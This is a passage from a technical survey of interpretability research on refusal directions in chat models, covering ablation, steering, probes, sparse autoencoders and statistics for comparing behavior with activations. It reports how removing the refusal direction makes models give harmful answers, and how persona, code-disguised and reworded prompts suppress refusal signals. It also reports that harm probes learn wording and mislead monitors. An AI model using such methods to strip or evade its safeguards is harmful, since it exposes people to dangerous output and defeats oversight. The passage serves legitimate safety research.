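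Arditi and colleagues ablate the refusal direction at every layer and token position, because a later layer could otherwise write it back into the residual stream. They steer by adding the direction at every token position, but at only one layer. If ablation stops the refusals, the model needed the direction to refuse those prompts. If steering makes the model refuse harmless prompts, adding the direction is enough to cause refusal. Strong interventions can damage the model's text, so careful researchers check that replies remain coherent and compare the effect with that of a random direction.

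The effect of steering may not be proportional to its strength. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) mapped activations in Llama 3 8B along the refusal direction and found two basins at many token positions, a deep one around the actual activation and a shallow one on the other side. If later layers correct small disturbances within a basin, a weak push would have little effect, but a stronger one could switch the model from answering to refusing.

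### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and used 32 more of each to choose among them. They then tested the chosen direction on 100 new harmful prompts and 100 new harmless ones. The models normally refused nearly all the harmful prompts, but with the direction ablated they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless prompts. The researchers detected refusals by looking for stock phrases and separately used a guard model to check whether the replies were harmful.

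In one example, steering made Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. A black-box auditor who saw this reply would record a safety concern as the reason for the refusal, although the added steering vector caused it.

Ablation had little effect on most other abilities. In the largest model of each family, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moved by at most 1.4 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this test comes close to subjects that models refuse, such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes.

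They also measured how often six of the models gave harmful answers to 159 prompts from HarmBench. For this test they removed the direction from the weights, which is mathematically equivalent to ablating it from the activations.

| Model | Harmful answers before ablation | After ablation, with default system prompt | After ablation, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
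| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer puts before the conversation. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety rules, and with it the two larger Llama-2 models gave few harmful answers even after ablation, so something other than this direction must be able to prevent such answers. Qwen's system prompt is minimal and made little difference. Further tests suggested that the content of the prompts only partly explained the difference between the two model families, and that the families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

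The results also depend on details of the setup. When Piras and colleagues removed a single direction from Llama-2 7B, the model gave no harmful answers, and they report that they could not reproduce the 22.6 percent figure.

Arditi and colleagues present their work as proof that a refusal direction exists, but leave open what it represents. The name describes the direction's effect when researchers intervene on it, but the direction could also represent harm or danger.

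### How many directions?

If refusal depends on one direction, that direction should work on prompts very different from those used to compute it. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this by translating harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and ablated each one in three models. Compliance with harmful prompts then approached or exceeded 90 percent in every language where the models had previously refused reliably. Directions from different languages were also nearly parallel, as measured by cosine similarity (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for orthogonal ones).

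Yet the models did not refuse equally often in every language. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 percent of the harmful prompts in English, 25 percent in Japanese and 83 percent in Yoruba. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. The silhouette score, which measures this separation, was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. These figures support the explanation only weakly, because separation was worse in German than in Yoruba, yet the model complied with only 3.5 percent of the harmful German prompts. Languages can also share a refusal direction and still differ in refusal rates, because the rates depend on how far each prompt's activation lies along that direction.

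Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until it controlled refusal with few side effects, rather than averaging activations. The resulting direction worked about as well as the difference in means under ablation, and reduced the loss on TruthfulQA by 40 percent on average across seven models.

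They then looked for several orthogonal directions b₁, …, bₙ such that every mixture of them also controls refusal:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

The mixtures form a cone. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative, which includes the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example. The cone excludes negative values of λ because they could weaken refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In smaller models, more of the directions inside the larger cones worked poorly.

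Several orthogonal directions might still belong to one mechanism. If r and v are orthogonal, removing v from an activation leaves h · r unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute non-linear functions of the whole activation, so removing v can still change h · r there. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two orthogonal refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that leave each other unchanged throughout the network, a property they call representational independence. They found several that controlled refusal significantly better than a random direction, although each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together had a greater effect than ablating the difference in means.

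These experiments show that several directions can control refusal. They are weaker evidence that the model ordinarily uses all of them, because an optimizer may find a vector that triggers refusal but rarely matters in normal use. Wollschläger and colleagues partly answer this objection. They optimized strings of text to weaken the first independent direction and got harmful answers in 36 percent of cases, so changing the prompt alone can affect that direction. They acknowledge that using the same target replies in all their searches may have hidden more distinct mechanisms.

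Piras and colleagues object to requiring that directions be orthogonal. They used a self-organizing map, which spreads a grid of points over a cloud of data, to place 16 points among the activations on harmful prompts. Subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from each point gives 16 directions. With only one point, the method reduces to the difference in means. Many of the 16 directions were similar, and in all eight models a combination of two to seven accounted for refusal better than the single directions did. The comparison somewhat favors the combinations, because they chose the best from up to 512 trials and because removing seven directions also removes more information unrelated to refusal.

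In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) go further and describe refusal as non-linear. They reduced the activations of six small models to a few dimensions and scored how well harmful and harmless prompts separated, where 0 means complete overlap and −1 very strong separation. The best scores were −0.40 to −0.51 with PCA, a linear method, and −0.65 to −0.89 with UMAP, a non-linear one. They also report sub-clusters. But PCA keeps the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not these separate the two sets, so some other single direction could separate them much better. UMAP draws neighboring points together and can exaggerate clusters. The labels also recorded whether a prompt was harmful, not whether the model refused it.

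Much of this dispute arises because researchers are asking different questions. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) ask how many directions a researcher needs to control refusal reliably before adding more helps little. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, one direction was enough for refusals that came from safety training, but different ways of computing a direction produced distinct ones that worked about equally well. One direction can therefore be enough to control refusal even when a model has many that would work.

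The result did not extend to refusals in general. Wang, Miehling and colleagues also computed directions from pairs of refusing and helpful replies to harmless questions, and tested them on prompts that told the model to refuse everything. Even five directions did not reliably control refusal. This fits the Llama-2 results, where a system prompt with safety rules still prevented most harmful answers after ablation, although the two experiments differ in many ways.

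Refusal directions may also differ depending on why the model refuses. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) computed separate directions for refusals due to missing knowledge and those due to safety. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, most strongly in Llama models, and the replies tended to give the type of reason that matched the added direction.

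### Harmfulness without refusal

Chat models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so the difference in means could represent either harmfulness or refusal. To tell the two apart, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful prompts that a model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. They compared the model's activations on these prompts with those on ordinary cases at two token positions.

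Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the prompt was harmful. Harmful prompts that the model answered lay closer to refused harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that it refused lay closer to answered harmless ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens, activations grouped by whether the model refused. Removing the template tokens made models refuse harmful prompts much less often, which suggests that refusal partly forms at those tokens.

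The difference in means at the last token of the request gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They described a request to the model and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For a request to bake a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed such answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

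A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction seems to promote words that models use when refusing, and may be shallower than a real decision to decline. If so, it may track openly worded refusals well but be a poor guide to deflection, omission or slanted answers.

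The separation also affects how an auditor should look for types of refusal. According to the same post, the harmfulness direction varies between risk categories, while the refusal direction is more uniform. An auditor who reads only the refusal direction could therefore miss differences between risk categories that are present a few tokens earlier. The harmfulness signal also stayed largely the same after Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

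Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were most similar around layer 12 and nearly orthogonal by layer 27. At layer 27, the researchers examined three kinds of prompts that get harmful answers despite safety training. Prompts that assign the model a persona left the harmfulness signal high but suppressed the refusal signal. Requests disguised as code suppressed both. Reworded requests suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model still answered, so a high reading along the refusal direction does not guarantee a refusal, at least at this layer.

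They also computed directions from the first 32 tokens of the reply. For the persona prompts and the reworded requests, both signals were strong while the model wrote its harmful answer. Measurements taken only before the reply begins would miss this.

Chua and colleagues then trained the model to activate both directions together on harmful prompts. This cut the average success rate of the attacks they tested by more than three quarters. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so the improvement alone does not prove that linking the directions caused it.

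### Sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far require the researcher to choose a contrast in advance, such as harmful against harmless. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns directions without labels. It is based on the idea that a model uses overlapping directions to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so each number in an activation helps represent many concepts. Hildebrandt and colleagues describe an SAE as expanding the activation into a larger space in which only a few numbers are active at a time.

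An encoder first computes a value for each latent, f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1, plus a constant c:

ĥ = c + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

In the standard version, training minimizes

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstructed activation, and the second penalizes active latents. Increasing λ reduces the number of active latents but makes the reconstruction less accurate. An SAE for activations of 4,096 numbers might have 65,536 latents, with perhaps fifty active on a given token.

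To look for refusal, a researcher finds latents that are more active on refused prompts than on answered ones, then names each one after reading the texts that activate it most. SAEs are attractive for finding groups of refusals because they are trained without labels. One latent might be for medical dosages and another for song lyrics. Like the names of clusters in a behavioral map, these names are hypotheses, which the researcher can test by ablating or steering along the latent's direction. An SAE can also split one concept across several latents, and its imperfect reconstruction may leave out the part of the activation that matters for refusal.

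### Why probes can mislead

A probe does use labels. A linear probe computes a score from an activation,

score = w · h + b

and predicts a refusal if the score is above zero. Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until the predictions fit the labeled examples as well as possible.

With few enough examples, the fit can be perfect whatever the labels are. On a flat page, a straight line can separate any three points of two colors, provided the points are not in a row. Four points at the corners of a square are too many if opposite corners share a color. More generally, suppose there are n prompts and activations have m numbers. Let yᵢ be +1 if the model refused prompt i and −1 if it answered. A perfect probe exists if w and b can satisfy

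w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every prompt i

These are n equations with m + 1 unknowns. If n is no larger than m + 1, they have a solution for any labels, except in special cases such as two prompts with identical activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, m is 4,096, so a linear probe can perfectly fit up to 4,097 prompts even if the labels are random. A theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that even with 8,194 prompts, a linear probe can perfectly fit half of all possible labelings.

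A probe's perfect accuracy on a few hundred training prompts is no evidence that the model represents refusal. The researcher has to test the probe on new prompts. A useful control is to shuffle the labels and train a second probe. It may fit its training set just as well, but it should do no better than chance on new prompts.

New prompts from the same datasets are still not a strict enough test. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models to distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on unseen prompts from the training datasets. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets, but its detailed results show drops of 4 to 21 points for benign prompts and 56 to 99 points for malicious ones.

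One probe on Llama 3.1 70B correctly labeled 94.6 percent of the new benign prompts but less than 1 percent of the new harmful ones. It labeled almost every new prompt benign, so its high score on the benign ones doesn't show that it could tell the two kinds apart. A likely reason is that the malicious training examples were mostly questions and the benign ones mostly instructions, while the new harmful prompts were also instructions.

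Further experiments support this explanation. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 percent on the original datasets, usually above 95. A probe could therefore do well on these datasets from wording alone, without detecting harmfulness. Wang, Wei and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent, keeping the grammar the same. The probes still labeled 63 to 92 percent of these innocent prompts as malicious. Most of the errors disappeared when GPT-4o paraphrased the prompts to change their form. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the innocent versions of AdvBench prompts rose from 21 to 96 percent. The probes also mislabeled 40 to 80 percent of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

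These probes had largely learned the form and vocabulary of their training prompts. The models may still have a more general representation of harmfulness, which better training data or another method might find. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* uses one direction per layer and reports an average F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, of 89.3 out of 100 on eight benchmarks with the model OLMo2-7B. Predicting refusal is a different task from predicting harmfulness, and its labels should come from the model's own replies.

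The same problem can affect the difference in means. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful prompts from AdvBench and similar collections and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, so the direction may partly reflect differences in style. Their interventions reduce this concern, because removing a direction that represented only style should not stop refusals. But removing a direction that mixed style with refusal could also stop them.

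### From separation to cause

Claims about refusal in activations rest on three levels of evidence.

| Level | What the researcher shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Refused and answered prompts have different activations | The difference may be due to chance or to how the prompts are worded |
| Generalization | The same direction or probe works on new topics, datasets or languages | The model may not use the direction when it refuses |
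| Causal effect | Ablation prevents refusals and steering induces them | The model may have other ways to refuse, and the intervention may change more than refusal |

Researchers who want to test whether a refusal direction generalizes have to decide which prompts to hold out before they compute it. *Risk and Refusal*, for example, examines how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. The researchers excluded all prompts about suicide and self-harm when they computed the refusal directions, then tested whether the directions predicted refusals of such disclosures. They did this in six models but intervened on the activations in only two, so they have causal evidence for only those two.

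An auditor who wants to know whether two maps pick out the same prompts needs evidence of generalization as well as causal evidence. A direction can control refusals of harmful prompts but fail when the refusal comes from an instruction, as in the experiments by Wang, Miehling and colleagues. It can also control refusals under strong steering but predict them poorly in ordinary use, where the differences between prompts are much smaller.

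## How agreement between the two maps is measured

Researchers need a separate measure for each sense of agreement: on prompts, on groups and on cause.

### Agreement on prompts

The behavioral map gives each prompt a refusal rate, and the activation map gives it a projection onto the refusal direction, h · r. If the auditor labels each prompt as refused or answered, the usual measure of agreement is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a higher projection than a randomly chosen answered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose three refused prompts have projections of 7, 5 and 3, and two answered prompts have 4 and 2. The refused prompt has the higher projection in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

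AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be fairly high even when no usable threshold carries over to new prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives an example. The researchers trained probes for unsafe prompts on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous, and tested them on a similar collection, OR-Bench. AUROC on OR-Bench ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, depending on the model. But a threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic ones in OR-Bench, because the probes gave those prompts lower scores. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. The researchers set a monitor's threshold so that it flags as many benign prompts as the model refuses, then compare how many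 harmful prompts the monitor flags with how many the model refuses.

AUROC also ignores differences in refusal rate among prompts with the same label. The correlation between refusal rate and projection keeps them, but sampling error in the rates lowers it. Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

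Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that comes from real differences and not from noise. Suppose an auditor collects five replies per prompt, and the measured refusal rates have a variance of 0.100 across prompts. For each prompt, the auditor estimates the sampling variance as p(1 − p)/(n − 1), where p is the measured rate and n the number of replies. If these estimates average 0.019, the other 0.081 reflects real differences and the reliability is 0.81. The projection does not depend on sampling, so its reliability is practically 1. An observed correlation of 0.72 then becomes

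0.72 / √(0.81 × 1) = 0.80

The correction removes only random error. If the judge consistently labels lectures as refusals, the rates will be reliable but wrong. The correlation also measures how well a straight line fits, but a refusal rate must stay between 0 and 1 and probably follows an S-shaped curve as the projection increases. So even a projection that determined the refusal rate exactly could have a correlation below 1.

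### Agreement on groups

To compare two groupings of the same prompts, an auditor can count the pairs of prompts that both groupings put together or both keep apart. Suppose the behavioral map groups six refused prompts into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, while the activation map groups them into {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. Six prompts form 15 pairs. Both maps put four of these pairs together (ab, de, df and ef) and keep six apart, so they agree on 10 of 15, or 67 percent. This figure overstates the match, because random groupings with the same cluster sizes would agree on 51 percent of pairs on average.

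The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance. The first map puts 6 pairs together and the second puts 7 together, so by chance they would share 6 × 7/15 = 2.8. The index compares the four shared pairs with this number and with the average of 6 and 7, which serves as the maximum:

adjusted Rand index = (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32

On this index, identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The score depends on all the arbitrary clustering choices behind both maps. If a clustering method leaves many prompts without a cluster, the auditor also has to decide how to count them, and treating them as one large group could create meaningless agreement.

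Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the two maps without grouping prompts into clusters. The auditor computes the distance between every two prompts on each map, for example between the text embeddings of their replies on the black-box map and between their activations on the activation map. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists of distances, and it is high if prompts that are close together on one map are also close together on the other. Forty prompts give 780 distances per map, but these are not independent, because each prompt contributes to 39 of them. An ordinary significance test would therefore exaggerate the evidence that the maps agree.

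A permutation test solves this problem. The auditor shuffles which prompt on one map corresponds to which prompt on the other, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the p-value as

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data)/(1 + number of shuffles)

If 4 of 999 shuffles score at least as high, p is 0.005. The shuffles also show what score to expect by chance, which is not always zero. For instance, an auditor might measure the share of each prompt's k nearest neighbors that are the same on both maps. With n prompts, the expected overlap between unrelated maps is k/(n − 1), which is 5 percent for ten neighbors and 201 prompts.

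Gröger and colleagues also warn against reporting only the best layer. If 32 layers were independent of one another and unrelated to the behavioral map, at least one would pass a 5 percent test about 81 percent of the time. The true figure is lower because neighboring layers are similar, but it is still above 5 percent. Researchers can correct for this by searching all the layers again in every shuffle and comparing the best real score with the best score from each shuffle.

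The choice of measure can also change the result. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of more than 50 measures, describes tests of centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares similarities between data points much as RSA compares distances. In one experiment, researchers removed parts of a network's representation until the network's accuracy fell by more than 15 percent, but the CKA between the original and damaged representations stayed high. In another, moving a single data point reduced the CKA between two otherwise identical representations almost to zero. An auditor should therefore choose several measures before seeing the results and report them all.

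### Agreement on cause

Correlation cannot establish a shared cause, so the auditor has to derive a prediction from the behavioral map and test it by intervening on the activations. Suppose the map puts refusals about dosages and refusals about song lyrics in separate groups. If the groups have separate causes, ablating a direction computed from the dosage refusals should mainly affect dosages. If the refusal rate fell from 90 to 10 percent for dosages but only from 90 to 85 percent for lyrics, the result would fit the prediction, provided that ablating a random direction has no such effect. If both rates fell to 10 percent, a shared cause would be more likely. The auditor should also run the reverse test with a direction computed from the lyrics refusals, because the dosage refusals may be easier to disrupt.

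Even a successful intervention does not show that its direction is the only one that would work. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) explain why in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. A small change to an activation affects the logits approximately through a matrix of slopes, called the Jacobian. If this matrix maps some vector to zero, a researcher can add that vector to a steering vector and leave the logits almost unchanged. In two models, they used two methods to compute steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness and sentiment. The two vectors for a trait had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, so some pointed in partly opposite directions. Yet automatic classifiers found only small differences between the texts generated with them.

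Refusal was not among the traits tested. Two vectors will also seem equivalent if neither changes the text much, so the comparison is convincing only where each has a clear effect relative to no steering. Still, an auditor who finds that a direction controls refusal should describe it as one that works, without assuming that the model itself uses it.

### When topic explains the agreement

A permutation test can show only that the two maps are related in some way. They nearly always are, because topic affects both text embeddings and activations, so the maps can agree even if neither captures refusal.

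The model in the earlier example refused 30 of 40 dosage prompts and 2 of 40 exercise prompts. Suppose every dosage prompt gets a score of 1 and every exercise prompt a score of 0. Of the 32 × 48 = 1,536 pairs of a refused and an answered prompt, the refused prompt has the higher score in 1,140 and the same score in 376. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,140 + 188)/1,536, or 0.86. Activations that represented only the topic could reach the same AUROC. Within either topic, however, this score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

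Cui, Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in image-recognition networks in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022). They used 20 pictures to compare the first layers of two networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise. The CKA score was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for a trained network and its fine-tuned version. Pictures that resemble each other stay similar in the early layers of almost any network, so even unrelated networks appear to agree. After the researchers subtracted the similarity predicted from the pictures alone, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

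**An unrelated encoder as baseline.** For refusals, the auditor can make a similar adjustment with a text encoder that has no connection to the audited model. Let r(A,B) be the correlation between distances on the two maps, and let r(A,C) and r(B,C) be their correlations with distances between the encoder's embeddings of the prompts. The partial correlation is

(r(A,B) − r(A,C) × r(B,C)) / √((1 − r(A,C)²)(1 − r(B,C)²))

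If the maps correlate at 0.5 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with the encoder, the partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.49)/0.51, or 0.02. Nearly all the apparent agreement could then come from the text. The adjustment can also remove too much, because a good encoder detects harmful requests, and the model may respond to some of the same features. It can also miss real similarity. Cui and colleagues tested whether their adjusted version of RSA could tell pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. It identified every trained pair in the first two of eight blocks of layers, but at most 8 percent in any later block, though the trained networks may also have differed more in those later blocks.

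A classifier that reads only the prompt text provides a simpler baseline for agreement on prompts. In the XSTest experiment, the best such classifier had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for probes on four models. On OR-Bench, the classifier scored 0.64 and the probes 0.67 to 0.84, so the probes' smallest lead over the classifier fell from 0.15 to 0.03. The labels in both experiments describe whether a prompt is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it, but an auditor can use the same comparison for refusals. The baseline has to be strong, because even a weak probe would look good next to prompt length alone, which scored 0.51 in the XSTest experiment.

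**Matched prompts.** The auditor can also hold the topic fixed by writing pairs of prompts about the same drug, in nearly the same words, where the model refuses one and answers the other. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* uses matched sets of four prompts, along with controlled training, to separate refusal from the content of the prompts and the model's training history. Matching also separates features that usually occur together. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* gives the example of pictures of faces, where one network might rely only on hair and another only on eyes. The two networks can have a high CKA score because faces normally have both. When researchers generated images that broke the link between such features, the similarity fell sharply.

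To check that the two maps don't agree only because the refusal direction tracks topic, the auditor can hold out a topic such as dosage. The auditor computes the direction without any dosage prompts, then tests it only on dosage prompts. This works only if the model refuses some of those prompts and answers others. The permutation test can also control for topic if prompts are shuffled only within their topic, because every shuffle then preserves whatever agreement the topic produces.

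An ordinary permutation test can be far too lenient. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) examines how models respond to prompts written in various encodings. Its probe for the content of the prompts would have passed a permutation test on fourteen encodings, but the paper reports success on only two, after comparing the probe with a baseline in which decoding was impossible.

### What outputs can determine in principle

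Suppose an auditor removed all these confounds and recorded the model's outputs without error. The record would still leave the coordinates of the refusal direction undetermined. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that rotating the residual stream changes nothing in a model's outputs if the weights rotate in the opposite sense. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that QᵀQ is the identity. Replace every activation and weight matrix as follows:

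activation: h → Qh

weights that read from the residual stream: W → WQᵀ

weights that write to the residual stream: V → QV

A reading matrix now computes (WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh, as before. This holds at every layer and in the final step that produces the logits, so no one can tell the two models apart by prompting them. In the two-number example, r was (0.6, 0.8) and a harmful prompt had activation (5, 5) and projection 7. A quarter turn changes r to (−0.8, 0.6) and the activation to (−5, 5). Both coordinates of r have changed, but the projection is still (−5)(−0.8) + 5 × 0.6 = 7.

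The proof depends on how the model normalizes activations between layers. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, divides an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates. A rotation does not change that quantity, so the order of rotating and normalizing does not matter. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which the researcher must first move into the next weight matrix. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation would change the result. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the subtraction into the neighboring weights, which turns the model into an equivalent one with RMSNorm. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses the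 same symmetry to prove limits on what anyone can learn about a model's weights by querying it.

The rotation argument shows that outputs cannot reveal a direction's coordinates, and that comparing coordinates between separately trained models is meaningless without first aligning them. It does not rule out determining the geometry of the activations from outputs, because rotations preserve lengths, angles and distances. Rotations therefore leave every measure of agreement described above unchanged, including the effects of ablation.

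*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes how the final representations of two models are related when both models assign exactly the same probability to every next token after every text. If those representations have the same number of dimensions and use all of them, an invertible linear map turns one model's representations into the other's. Such a map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so distances and angles may differ between the models, but a linear probe could still separate the same prompts in both. *All or None* (2024) relaxes the two conditions on dimensions by using a looser definition of equivalence.

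Even this partial guarantee requires exactly equal outputs. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose output probabilities are arbitrarily close in average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, even though no linear map relates their representations. An auditor who samples replies can establish only that two models' outputs are close, not that they are equal. The guarantee also covers only the final representation, whereas researchers usually find refusal directions in earlier layers.

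A complete record of a fixed model's outputs would contain its refusal rate for every prompt, so its activations could add nothing about how it behaves. No one can compile such a record, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁵ different fifty-token prompts. Activations can therefore help predict refusals, but only where the incomplete record leaves them uncertain.

Holding the model fixed also matters. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* points out that a model may answer a harmful prompt written in an unusual encoding for two reasons. Its activations may no longer represent the harm, or they may represent it without triggering a refusal. The refusal rate could be the same in both cases, but the developer needs more or better safety data in the first case and needs to repair the link between recognizing harm and refusing in the second.

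### What token probabilities add

In the earlier two-token example, a grey-box auditor could read the refusal probability of 0.88 from a single query, while a black-box auditor would need about 1,060 replies to estimate it with a standard error of 0.01. With token probabilities, even rarely refused prompts therefore have a precise score to compare with their projections.

Most refusals take more than one token, which complicates the score. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several standard refusal phrases. This favors short phrases. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a two-token phrase has a probability of 0.25 and a six-token phrase only 0.016. The sum also counts some replies twice if one phrase on the list is the beginning of another. To correct for length, the researchers also divide each phrase's log-probability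 by its number of tokens and take the highest result. This makes comparisons between languages fairer, but the result is no longer a probability. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead compares the logits of 26 refusal expressions with those of 21 expressions typical of compliance. All are in English, and some, such as "dangerous", can easily appear in a helpful answer. To reduce such errors, the researchers compare the scores with those of matched harmful and benign prompts. Both methods look for open refusals and could miss a slanted answer.

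Token probabilities may also reveal structure that no list of phrases captures. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (October 2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty arranged a model's logits in a large matrix. Each row corresponds to a prompt, and each column pairs a possible start of the reply with a possible next token. Each entry is the log-probability of that token after the prompt and the start of the reply, minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary. A row therefore records how the model would continue one prompt after many possible starts of the reply.

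A matrix has rank d if d of its rows are enough to build all the others as weighted sums. The researchers found that these matrices have approximately low rank in models from the OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba families, with up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 reply openings. The final layer limits the rank of the logits for a single next token, but that limit does not explain the low rank for longer replies. The contribution of the i-th dimension is roughly proportional to i^−α, with α slightly above 1/2 for most models and 0.536 for OLMo-7B. When α is above 1/2, the number of dimensions needed for a given relative accuracy stops growing as the matrix gets larger. An untrained version of OLMo-1B had an α of 0.374, so the structure comes from training.

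The weights that express one prompt's row as a combination of other rows also work for new continuations. For 50 test prompts, the researchers used these weights to combine OLMo-1B's logits on unrelated prompts and predict how it would continue each test prompt. The predictions were closer to the model's real probabilities than those of an earlier training checkpoint, but computing the weights required logits from the test prompt itself.

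Golowich, Liu and Shetty (December 2025) proved in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that an algorithm with access to logits can efficiently learn a close copy of any model whose logit rank is low enough. Learning from sampled replies alone is probably intractable in the worst case, even at rank 2, so token probabilities may make learning feasible as well as reduce the number of queries. Real models do not clearly meet the theorem's assumption that the approximation error falls as a high inverse power of the rank. In OLMo2-1B, the error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it would require a rank about a thousand times higher. The theorem also assumes that each query returns log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but commercial services that offer log-probabilities typically return them only for the most likely tokens.

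Unlike a text embedding, a row of the logit matrix depends on the audited model, which is an advantage for an auditor. The auditor could subtract the mean row for answered prompts from the mean row for refused ones to get a refusal direction without seeing any activations. RSA could then compare distances between rows with distances between activations. Golowich and colleagues leave concept extraction and safety applications as open questions, and no published study appears to have used low logit rank to examine refusal.

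## Whether internal signals predict which prompts are refused

A model's activations on a prompt can often predict a refusal before the model generates any tokens. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on the activation at the prompt's last token. The probes made a prediction only when a calibration step suggested that it would be right at least 90 percent of the time. On WildJailbreak, a collection of malicious and benign prompts, they made predictions for 83 percent of the prompts and were right on more than 90 percent of those. On KnownUnknown, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, they made predictions for only about 15 percent.

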